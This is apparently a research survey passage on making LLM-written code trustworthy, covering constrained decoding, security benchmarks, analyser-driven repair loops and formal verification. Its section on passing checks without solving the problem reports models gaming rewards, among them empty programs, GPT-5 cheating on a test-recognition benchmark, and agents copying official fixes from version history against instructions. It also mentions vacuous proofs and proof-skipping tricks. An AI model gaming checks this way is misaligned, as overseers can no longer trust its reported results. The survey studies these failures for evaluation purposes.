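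Another remedy is to change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the constraint switched on and rewards it for good complete outputs, so that it learns to avoid tokens like A.

### When the rule forbids valid code

The distortion matters most when a rule is incomplete and blocks valid outputs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested this with the TypeScript software from Mündler and colleagues and the same six models. All six models wrote programs for HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and the weakest and strongest also wrote them for a second set, MBPP. Each model attempted every task ten times at each of three temperatures, with and without the constraint, which produced about 104,000 programs in total.

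Unconstrained models did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in the other two the difference was not statistically significant. With Qwen-2.5-32B at temperature 0.1, 82.3 percent of the unconstrained programs for HumanEval passed all their tests, compared with 72.3 percent of the constrained ones. The constraint was meant to prevent compilation errors, but it reduced the share of programs that compiled from 98.1 to 90.9 percent. Mündler and colleagues had reported a small gain from constraining the model, but the later result is more convincing because it is based on repeated runs and significance tests.

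Each program had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Of Qwen's constrained programs, 3.5 percent reached one of these limits, while unconstrained programs almost never did. Unfinished programs can therefore explain at most 3.5 of the ten percentage points that Qwen lost.

In one example, a model writing a function to count palindromes tried to call a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that it would define further down. TypeScript allows this, but the constraint software does not support it. After the model had written `is`, the software blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

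Such conflicts were common. The constraint software would have rejected 982 (23 percent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints. Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs the software accepts. After training, Qwen's HumanEval score with constraints rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, but the retrained model still scored higher without them, at 82.0 percent.

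They tested a complete rule using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They compared unconstrained output with output constrained by a complete grammar, and then removed small features from the grammar. One version forbade the optional space before an equals sign, so a model had to write `port= 80` instead of `port = 80`. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the correct answer.

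| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar improved the smallest model's score by 54 percent in relative terms and Qwen-2.5-32B's by 2.5 percent. The largest model gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. But forbidding a space that has no effect on a file's meaning cut that model's score by 97 percent, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments harmed none of the three models.

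These results complicate the usual preference for soundness over completeness. If a payment gate wrongly rejects a payment, the agent loses that payment and can ask a person for help. But when constrained decoding wrongly rejects a token, the model continues from a worse partial output, which may degrade everything it writes afterwards. Biagiola and colleagues still put soundness first, because there is no guarantee without it, but their results mean that developers should measure how often a rule rejects good outputs before relying on it.

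### Format limits and reasoning

Even a complete rule can reduce accuracy if it leaves a model less room to reason. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for the answers either in free text or in a format such as JSON. For six open-weight models, the request for a format alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format by blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6 points. Formatted answers were usually shorter, and the models were most likely to get a problem wrong that they had solved in free text when the format greatly changed the answer's length.

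Other tests suggest that enforcement causes more of the loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), blocking tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, while asking for JSON changed scores by anywhere from a 5.7-point loss to a 3.4-point gain. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes such differences to how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent in every format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points when it had to use a structured one.

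Most of the newer commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested scored as well or nearly as well when asked for a format. But one, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when the software enforced a grammar for XML, another data format. It often filled the answer field with a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution. Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for JSON only.

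The best remedy tested is to let the model solve the problem in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Compared with solving and formatting in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. It roughly doubles the number of tokens, but it does not weaken the guarantee as long as other software reads only the formatted answer.

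### Well-formed outputs can be insecure

A format rule does not affect whether an action is wise. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that a schema does not change which function a model chooses to call. A payment to a criminal's account can be correctly formatted, and a command that deletes a customer database can be valid SQL. A developer could write a narrower grammar that leaves out the delete command, but only after deciding that the model should never use it.

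*SPLASH* (2026) points out that a scanner can easily find a dangerous command in a program, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Constrained decoding has the same problem. If a web page shows customers' invoices without checking who is asking, every token in its code may be acceptable. Blocking that code would require a rule that defines which data is private and who may see it.

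Even AGDecode's much stronger rules leave gaps. Maghera and colleagues show part of a sorting function that passed their checks. It begins with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the array pointer is null. Without that line, AGDecode blocks the model from writing code that reads from the array. But C developers can switch off assertions when they build the released version, which removes the check.

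The function also mishandles empty arrays. It loops while a counter is less than `arr_size - 1`, and `arr_size` is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. If the array is empty, subtracting 1 from zero gives the largest value the type can hold, usually 4,294,967,295, and the loop reads memory outside the array. AGDecode's rules in this experiment cover null pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables, but not array bounds.

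## Scanning and testing code that a model has written

Developers can let a model write freely, without controlling each token, and then check the finished program with ordinary software. A scanner or a set of tests reports faults, the model repairs them, and the checks run again. This removes many flaws of certain kinds. But a program that passes may still be insecure, and some programs pass only because they no longer work as intended.

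### How insecure is generated code?

A program can do everything its users want and still be open to attack. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web calculator. An easy way to build one is to pass the user's input to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. It turns `2 + 3` into 5, but it will also run malicious code that an attacker enters.

In BaxBench, a model has to write 28 web applications in each of 14 software frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Functional tests check that each application works, and then exploits written by security experts attack it while it runs, for instance by trying to read files it should not reveal. An application counts as secure only if it passes every test and every exploit fails. Attackers may know other exploits, so the true share of secure programs can be lower than the score but not higher. In early 2025, the most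 capable model, OpenAI's o1, produced working applications for 60 percent of tasks. The best score for applications that both worked and were secure was 35 percent, and exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, which tests agents on real projects with an average of 236,000 lines of code. For each task, the researchers found a feature in which developers had once fixed a vulnerability. They went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning the vulnerability. The project's older tests check that the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check that it doesn't have the same vulnerability.

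The agent that wrote the most working code, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working feature in 57.0 percent of tasks and one that was also secure in 11.8 percent. One task involved the password check in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's version returned immediately if a password was missing or unusable, so an attacker could learn which usernames exist by timing the responses. The secure version does dummy work so that every check takes about the same time.

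Endor Labs, which sells security tools for code, runs newer agents on a slightly modified version of SusVibes. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with September results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column is the share of working solutions that are secure.

| Model and agent software | Tested in 2026 | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Secure share (%) |
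|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | February | 55.3 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | March | 78.2 | 10.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

The share of working code that was secure tripled between March and September, but more than half of the working code was still vulnerable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, reports a similar gap, with leading agents writing working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

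Other tests also find a gap between working and secure code, though its size depends on the tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, funded by the security company Checkmarx. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of 200 tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the relevant security flaw. *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, from the security vendor Veracode, reports higher scores on the company's own test. More than 100 models passed 56 percent of its security checks on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 68 percent. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking by October and that progress was still slow.

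Earlier studies had found high rates of vulnerable code. Livshits summarises one by Yan and colleagues, in which various models produced such code in 9.8 to 42.1 percent of cases.

### Are people any better?

SusVibes cannot be used to compare the security of models' code with that of human programmers, because it includes only features that people first implemented insecurely. The original programmers would score zero on security only because the researchers left out the features they implemented securely.

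Most direct comparisons of model-written and human-written code involve older models. Chong and colleagues (also summarised by Livshits) compared C programs by GPT-4o with human-written ones. Using static analysis, they found 11.2 percent more security issues in the model's solutions to programming puzzles and 7.1 percent more in its implementations of standard algorithms. The model often left out defensive code, such as checks that data fits in the memory set aside for it.

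Kadam cites two studies with contrasting results. In one, people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people who did not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In the other, researchers gave GitHub Copilot situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code more often than it wrote the fix, but it made the mistake less consistently than the developers had. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, rebuilds 105 such situations from C and C++ projects to allow a fairer comparison. Its tasks still come only from situations where developers made mistakes, so its results cannot show how often programmers write insecure code in ordinary work.

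### From alert to repair

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 156 working solutions on SusVibes, of which 67 were secure, but the functional test results did not show which ones. Finding the flaws takes a separate check, and automatic checks are much cheaper than manual review. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 solutions by hand would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour each at $100 an hour, while the model's whole run cost $672.

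A static analyser examines a program without running it. Simple analysers such as Bandit and Semgrep mainly look for patterns in the code, like a call to `eval`. More advanced ones such as CodeQL also follow data through the program.

Suppose a model has written a web page that looks up a customer's invoices in a database:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")`

This works for a customer called Smith. But if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It then looks for invoices where the customer is x or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the visitor gets everyone's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in.

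The repair loop has five steps:

1. The analyser marks the places where outside data enters the program, here the form field that supplies `name`, and the places where such data is dangerous, here the command text in `db.execute`.
2. It follows the data through the program and finds a path between the two with no safeguard on the way.
3. It reports the line, the type of flaw and often a suggested remedy.
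4. The model receives the report and rewrites the line as `db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", (name,))`. The database now receives the command and the name separately, so it treats the name purely as a value to look up.
5. The analyser runs again and finds no dangerous path. Tests confirm that Smith's invoices still appear and that the attack text returns none.

The tests are needed because deleting the line would also clear the analyser's warning. A functional test with a customer named O'Brien might have exposed the original flaw by accident, since the apostrophe breaks the command.

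### How often analysers are right

Analysers are deterministic, but they miss many flaws and raise many false alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people review 1,080 generated code samples and found 61 percent of them secure. Semgrep classified a similar share, 60 percent, as secure, but its verdicts matched the human ones for only 65 percent of samples. CodeQL's verdicts matched for 61 percent, the same rate as labelling every sample secure.

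The results also depend heavily on the kind of code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that three models had written for three Python benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, a set of short tasks that cover many kinds of weakness, between 62 and 87 percent of the working programs failed a security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6 percent of these insecure programs, so a model that repaired everything they reported would have left the rest unchanged.

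RiskyPy deliberately uses tasks that tend to trigger analysers. On these tasks, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 80 to 94 percent of the insecure programs, but 39 to 52 percent of the working programs they flagged were safe. A flag therefore made it only slightly more likely that a program was insecure.

### Does the loop make code safer?

The loop looks very effective when measured by the number of alerts. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) had two small models repair their own code using reports from a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, a tool that explores the paths a program can take. They also gave the models examples of earlier successful repairs. Vulnerabilities fell by 96 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the rate of critical security defects for CodeLlama-7B fell from 58.6 to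 22.2 percent.

Such figures can mislead if the tool that guides the repair also measures the result. Lunghi and colleagues therefore judged security by separate means: tests for SecEvalPlus, exploits for BaxBench, and another language model for RiskyPy. They compared several ways of using an analyser, including two that work quite differently:

- **FDSP** gives the model a Bandit report on the finished program, has it propose several fixes, and repeats this for up to five rounds.
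- **Steering** runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If there is an alert, the software deletes the line, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. Unlike constrained decoding, this does not make the flawed line impossible, because the model can ignore the advice.

They also tested Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark that suits analysers best. The last column shows how much text the model wrote, relative to a single attempt.

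| Method | Works (%) | Secure (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 96.3 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 1× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 9.8× |
| Steering | 82.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 1.7× |

All three methods produced more programs that both worked and were secure, but each also broke some working programs. Self-Refine did almost as well as the other two, so the analyser was not needed for much of the gain. Steering achieved its gain with far fewer resources. The security figures are somewhat uncertain because two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. The judging model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

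The other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly with any method. They could often make a local change, such as replacing one function with a safer one, but broke the program when a fix required restructuring it.

On BaxBench, the analyser made results worse. The applications run in isolated containers, and the task requires them to accept connections from outside. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this, because on an ordinary computer it can expose a program to the whole network. The prompt gave the task priority over conflicting alerts, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that exploits could attack fell from 32.1 to 22.2 percent, largely because attackers, like users, could no longer reach them. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9 to 28.6 percent.

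A developer can avoid this failure by switching off the rule for that project, but someone first has to notice that the alert is false. Human programmers tend to ignore analysers that raise too many false alarms, whereas these models acted on alerts they should have ignored.

Kadam's experiments raise a further doubt about repair loops, which use more computation than a single attempt. Kadam compared the loop with a method that used the same number of model calls to write several independent programs, then picked the best with the help of analysers. The loop was significantly better only on issue counts from its own analysers, not on BaxBench or other independent measures. In a wider comparison of 66 published techniques on one model, only one significantly beat the pick-the-best method at the technique's own main goal, which is no more than chance would produce.

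### More rounds can help or harm

Repeated revision is risky if nothing outside the model checks the result. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models revised programs ten times. Vulnerabilities accumulated faster in later rounds, and models asked to improve security often fixed obvious flaws while adding subtler ones. The code looked more sophisticated after each round, which could lead a developer to trust it more. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o and found that security got worse in 28.6 percent of cases even when the prompts asked for stronger security. Some revisions removed code that validated input.

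Extra rounds of repair are more useful with an outside check, but the quality of the check's report matters. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated rounds often made progress when the report pointed to an exact location and the repair stayed small. After a vague report, the model tended to change many files and then spend later rounds undoing the side effects. Yan and colleagues found that models good at following instructions repaired more flaws when GPT-4o explained CodeQL's messages than when they saw the raw messages. Chong and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o often added new vulnerabilities to safe code when asked to fix its own bugs.

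Trail of Bits describes how unit tests caught a bad fix. Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied code, had crashed on a user's files, and Claude traced the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash and would have passed a check for crashes alone. But the tool no longer produced any output, and the unit tests failed. The real cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's computer treated as the same.

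### Passing the check without solving the problem

A model that repeatedly receives a score may raise it in ways its developers did not intend. In one extreme case that Kadam reports, a model trained to improve code quality, with no reward for working code, learned to write empty programs or only comments. In another, GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of tasks on a benchmark designed to detect programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

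Less deliberate failures are probably more common in repair loops. A model may change the line that triggered an alert but leave the program vulnerable in some other way. Lunghi and colleagues found that analyser guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. In a user study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

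Agents can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that some agents ignored instructions and searched a project's version history for the official fix, while others reproduced fixes from their training data. According to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Claude Opus 5 at first appeared to write working, secure code for 46.4 percent of tasks, compared with 41.3 percent for Fable 5.1. After Endor Labs removed the solutions it judged to be memorised, the scores fell to 32.4 percent for Opus 5 and 37.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Copying a correct fix makes that program secure, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new feature for which no fix exists yet.

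According to Kadam, the usual remedies in the stronger studies are to credit quality only if the program also passes tests, and to judge the result with a different tool from the one that guided the repair, but few studies do both.

### Which flaws a fixed rule can exclude

Some flaws follow such a regular pattern that a rule can exclude them from a whole program. To prevent SQL injection, a company can require the command text in every `db.execute` call to be a constant, with outside data supplied separately. It can then refuse to release any program that breaks the rule. The check does not need to work out which data an attacker controls, and it also covers rarely used code paths, which tests may never reach.

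The guarantee holds only if all commands go through that function, so the company also has to block other routes to the database. The rule also rejects some harmless code, such as a page that sorts invoices by date or amount by joining one of two fixed words to the command. The programmer can write out two constant commands instead. Trail of Bits suggests extending the same idea to larger parts of a program by having models assemble ready-made, verified modules for tasks such as logging in instead of writing their own.

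The repaired invoice page still lets anyone read a customer's invoices by typing in that customer's name. Scanning rules miss this flaw, as constrained decoding does, because a missing permission check leaves no pattern to match. Lunghi and colleagues note that pattern-based rules also cannot detect faulty business logic or flaws that depend on how the program behaves when it runs.

Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, was missing a permission check on its error log. It published the log using a function meant for ordinary static files, which skips the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log and any sensitive data in it. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 avoided this mistake when it rewrote the feature, after reading how the program handled such files.

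Other flaws come from running correct steps in the wrong order. The html-sanitizer library removed dangerous HTML from text and then converted unusual characters to their standard forms. An attacker could write a script tag with full-width angle brackets, which the first step left in place as plain text and the second turned into working HTML. The library would have satisfied a rule that all text must pass through a sanitiser.

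In Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains, one operation stored an array's new length before copying its contents. This could make later checks on the array's limits pass when they should have failed. The fix was to copy the contents first. Haynes points out that if someone restored the original order, every functional test in the project would still pass. Only the security test would fail, and the developers wrote it after the flaw was found.

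## Proving that generated code meets a specification

Tests check a program only on the inputs somebody chose. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification on every input. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

Proof checking works well even when the author of the proof is unreliable. If a language model writes a hundred wrong proofs and one right one, the checker will reject the hundred, however convincing they look. It treats proofs written by people the same way. The user has to trust the checker, which can be much smaller than the software that found the proof.

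Much of the research on language models uses Lean, Dafny or Verus. Lean is a language for both programs and proofs, and a small core called the kernel makes the final check. Dafny is a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both need less detailed proofs than Lean because the author adds hints to the program and a solver, like the one AGDecode calls while a model is writing, works out the missing steps. Their users must therefore also trust the solver.

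These tools also offer ways to skip a proof, which help people who write proofs in stages but also let a model avoid proving its code correct. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, `assume(false)` makes the verifier assume something false, from which anything follows. A model could also replace the specification with `true`, which every program satisfies. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these among the tricks to block when testing models.

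### The largest number in a list

A specification usually has preconditions, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and writes only one postcondition:

- The result is at least 0.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a useless program can pass. The program ignores the list and returns 0. The checker correctly accepts its proof, which only has to show that 0 is at least 0. But for the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of the largest number, 7. The specification even forbids some correct answers, such as −2 for the list −5, −2.

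A better specification has a precondition and two postconditions:

- The list contains at least one number.
- The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
- The result is one of the numbers in the list.

The postconditions require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every other number in it. Together, they allow exactly one answer for each list. Without the first, a program could return some enormous number that isn't in the list, and without the second, it could return whichever number came first.

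A correct program stores the first number and goes through the rest, replacing the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here, the invariant is that after k numbers, the stored number is one of those k and at least as large as all of them. This is true when k is 1. If it is true for k, it is also true for k + 1, because the program either switches to a new number that is larger than all the earlier ones or keeps a number that is at least as large as the new one. At the end of the list, the invariant is the same as the two postconditions. The proof covers lists of any length, and no valid proof exists for the program that returns 0.

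### Success rates on benchmarks

Bursuc and colleagues coined the word "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. They gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof. A model usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages between attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
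|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| All tasks, at least one of nine models | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| VERINA, at least one model | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval, at least one model | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |

VERINA is an earlier benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, which Bursuc and colleagues translated into the other two languages. The Lean versions of the HumanEval problems come from CLEVER, another earlier benchmark. Both benchmarks originally required models to write the specification too.

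Dafny is probably easier because its whole numbers can grow without limit, whereas Verus also requires a proof that no number exceeds the machine's maximum. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do poorly in Lean because they have trained mostly on its mathematical proofs and not on proofs about programs. The comparison between languages is not exact, since some specifications changed in translation. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had poorly translated ones.

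Newer models are still much worse at writing proofs than code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 had the best scores for code, specifications and proofs. With one attempt per problem, it wrote working code for 97.5 percent of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2 percent. Given a correct program and specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for only 13.8 percent. Starting from a plain-English description, it produced all three for 6.8 percent.

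Feedback from the checker more than doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on a subset of 200 problems. The model proved 48.5 percent of them with up to ten rounds of repair using the checker's error messages, compared with 20.5 percent in ten independent attempts without those messages.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects rather than single functions. The agents were given 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and had 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, satisfied 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it could not prove often depended on the same few facts about the whole project, which it had not discovered. Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as solved, because a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong.

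### Verified software of real size

Agents with more time and expert guidance have verified much larger programs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report using Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, roughly 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework from scratch, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One resulting theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can display only `hello world` or one of a specified set of errors. This theorem covers the kernel's handling of memory, files, interrupts and several processors working at once.

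In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) verified a small engine for running JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often target such compilers because a web page can choose what they compile. Microsoft found that about 45 percent of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, involved just-in-time compilation. Ebner proved that no input can make the verified engine crash, for instance by executing an illegal instruction or touching memory it may not use. Ebner was the only person guiding the agents, which wrote about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks.

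These results weaken the old objection that proofs take too much work. Bursuc and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers verify only a tiny fraction of software because verification takes much more human labour than programming. Ebner's proof is about 75 times as long as the code, and Ebner says a proof of that length would be impractical for people to write but is feasible for agents.

AI has advanced just as quickly in pure mathematics, where it often uses the same proof checkers. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers, and a new bound that an AI system found on its own for a long-standing problem about the zeta function. The paper concludes that verification, once an overhead, is now essential to productivity. People cannot review work as fast as agents produce it, but a proof checker can.

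People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. *AI with Authority* argues more generally that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

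### Proofs that establish too little

A high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems in Dafny, using the prompts from an earlier project. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, which may explain why the model left them out. Most of the programs did work, as 92.6 percent passed the standard tests, but the proofs were not evidence of this.

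Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which requires each proof to refer to a named specification. Still, 11.5 percent of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8 percent failed on the LeetCode problems in *VeriContest*. Translating the programs into Rust or errors in the tests may have caused some of these failures, but incomplete specifications would also cause programs to fail. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the tests, only 41 percent passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes testing the specification.

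### Astrogator and readable specifications

If the specification is where mistakes remain, it helps to write it in a form the user can understand. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, present a system called Astrogator that does this for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Its specifications, called formal queries, look like this:

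`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

The query reads almost like English but is more precise. An Ansible program runs on one computer, the controller, and acts on others, so the query has to specify which computer each file is on. When Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, they meant both paths to be on the remote computer, but all six models wrote programs that copied the file from the controller.

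Astrogator checks a program in three steps:

1. It translates the query and the program into a simple mathematical language for changes to a computer, such as creating a file or installing a package. A hand-built database supplies details that users may not know, such as the exact name of a package on each operating system.
2. It runs both symbolically, using placeholders for unknown facts such as whether a file already exists. This produces a list of the conditions each one relies on and the changes it makes.
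3. It accepts the program if the program makes every change the query requires. The program may also make other changes or rely on extra conditions, and Astrogator can list these for the user to approve.

Each of the six models wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in total. According to tests on virtual machines, 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83 percent) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92 percent). About one in five of the programs it accepted was incorrect, compared with almost three in four of all the programs.

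Most of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted would have worked under some extra condition. In one task, 49 programs copied a file from the controller instead of from the remote computer, which would give the right result if the controller held an identical file. Three other programs always restarted a computer when the task was to restart it only if necessary, and Astrogator treated this as a permitted extra change. Astrogator also rejected some correct programs, mostly for trivial reasons, such as using a different but equally valid path or web address from the one in its database.

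Astrogator is deterministic, but these results are measured success rates, not a guarantee that a program does what the user wants. Nobody in the evaluation reviewed the extra changes and conditions, though a review might have exposed many of the errors. However, Councilman and colleagues wrote all the queries by hand. They expect a language model to write them in a finished system, where the user would have to notice any mistakes.

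### Who checks the specification?

Livshits doubts that developers used to accepting every change would read a specification carefully, and calls them the weakest link in systems like Astrogator. Livshits makes the same objection to a system that translates written policies into logic to check a model's answers. Leaving the specification entirely to a model would not yet solve the problem, because GPT-5.5 got 43 percent of specifications wrong on *VeriContest*.

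Defenders of verification can reply that a specification is shorter than the code, but this saves little reading for small programs. The median problem in *VeriContest* has 26 lines of specification and 33 lines of code, plus 94 lines of proof that nobody needs to read. The saving can be much greater for a general safety property of a large program. Ebner's main theorem takes only a few lines, though a reader must also understand the definitions behind it, including what counts as a crash.

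Specifications can also be tested. For *VeriContest*, Xie and colleagues made deliberately wrong outputs, mostly by introducing errors into correct programs, and checked whether the postconditions rejected them. This exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, in specifications that experts had already reviewed. One problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number was missing. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. In *Vero*, agents could submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and this also revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. However, Xie and colleagues could compare outputs with right answers because they already had a correct program for each problem, while a developer who asks a model for something new usually has only a few examples of right answers.

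The most convincing reply is that experts can write a specification once and others can reuse it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to define how a RISC-V processor works, because the organisation behind the design publishes a formal description. Ebner used the same description and parts of their framework. The rule that a program must never access memory it may not use applies to almost any program, so a company could require proof that programs follow it without asking individual developers to approve anything. Trail of Bits also calls for tools that prove a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour. When a model only reorganises code, the old version can serve as the specification.

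Livshits's objection remains strong for requirements specific to one application. No general specification can determine which employees may see which invoices, so somebody at the company has to write and check that rule.

### What a proof leaves out

Even with a good specification, a proof depends on assumptions about everything the program relies on. Proofs about software use a mathematical model of the hardware, and a real chip may behave differently. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich assume that a power failure never leaves a disk sector half written. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V description.

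Many proofs cover source code but not the machine code compiled from it, so a faulty compiler could make a verified program insecure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this problem by proving their theorems about the machine code, and so does Ebner.

Library code is another common gap in verification. Verus lets a programmer mark a function as trusted without verifying it, which is convenient for code that somebody else wrote. Astrogator relies on hand-written descriptions of Ansible's built-in functions, and it accepted one incorrect program because a function behaved in a way its documentation apparently did not mention.

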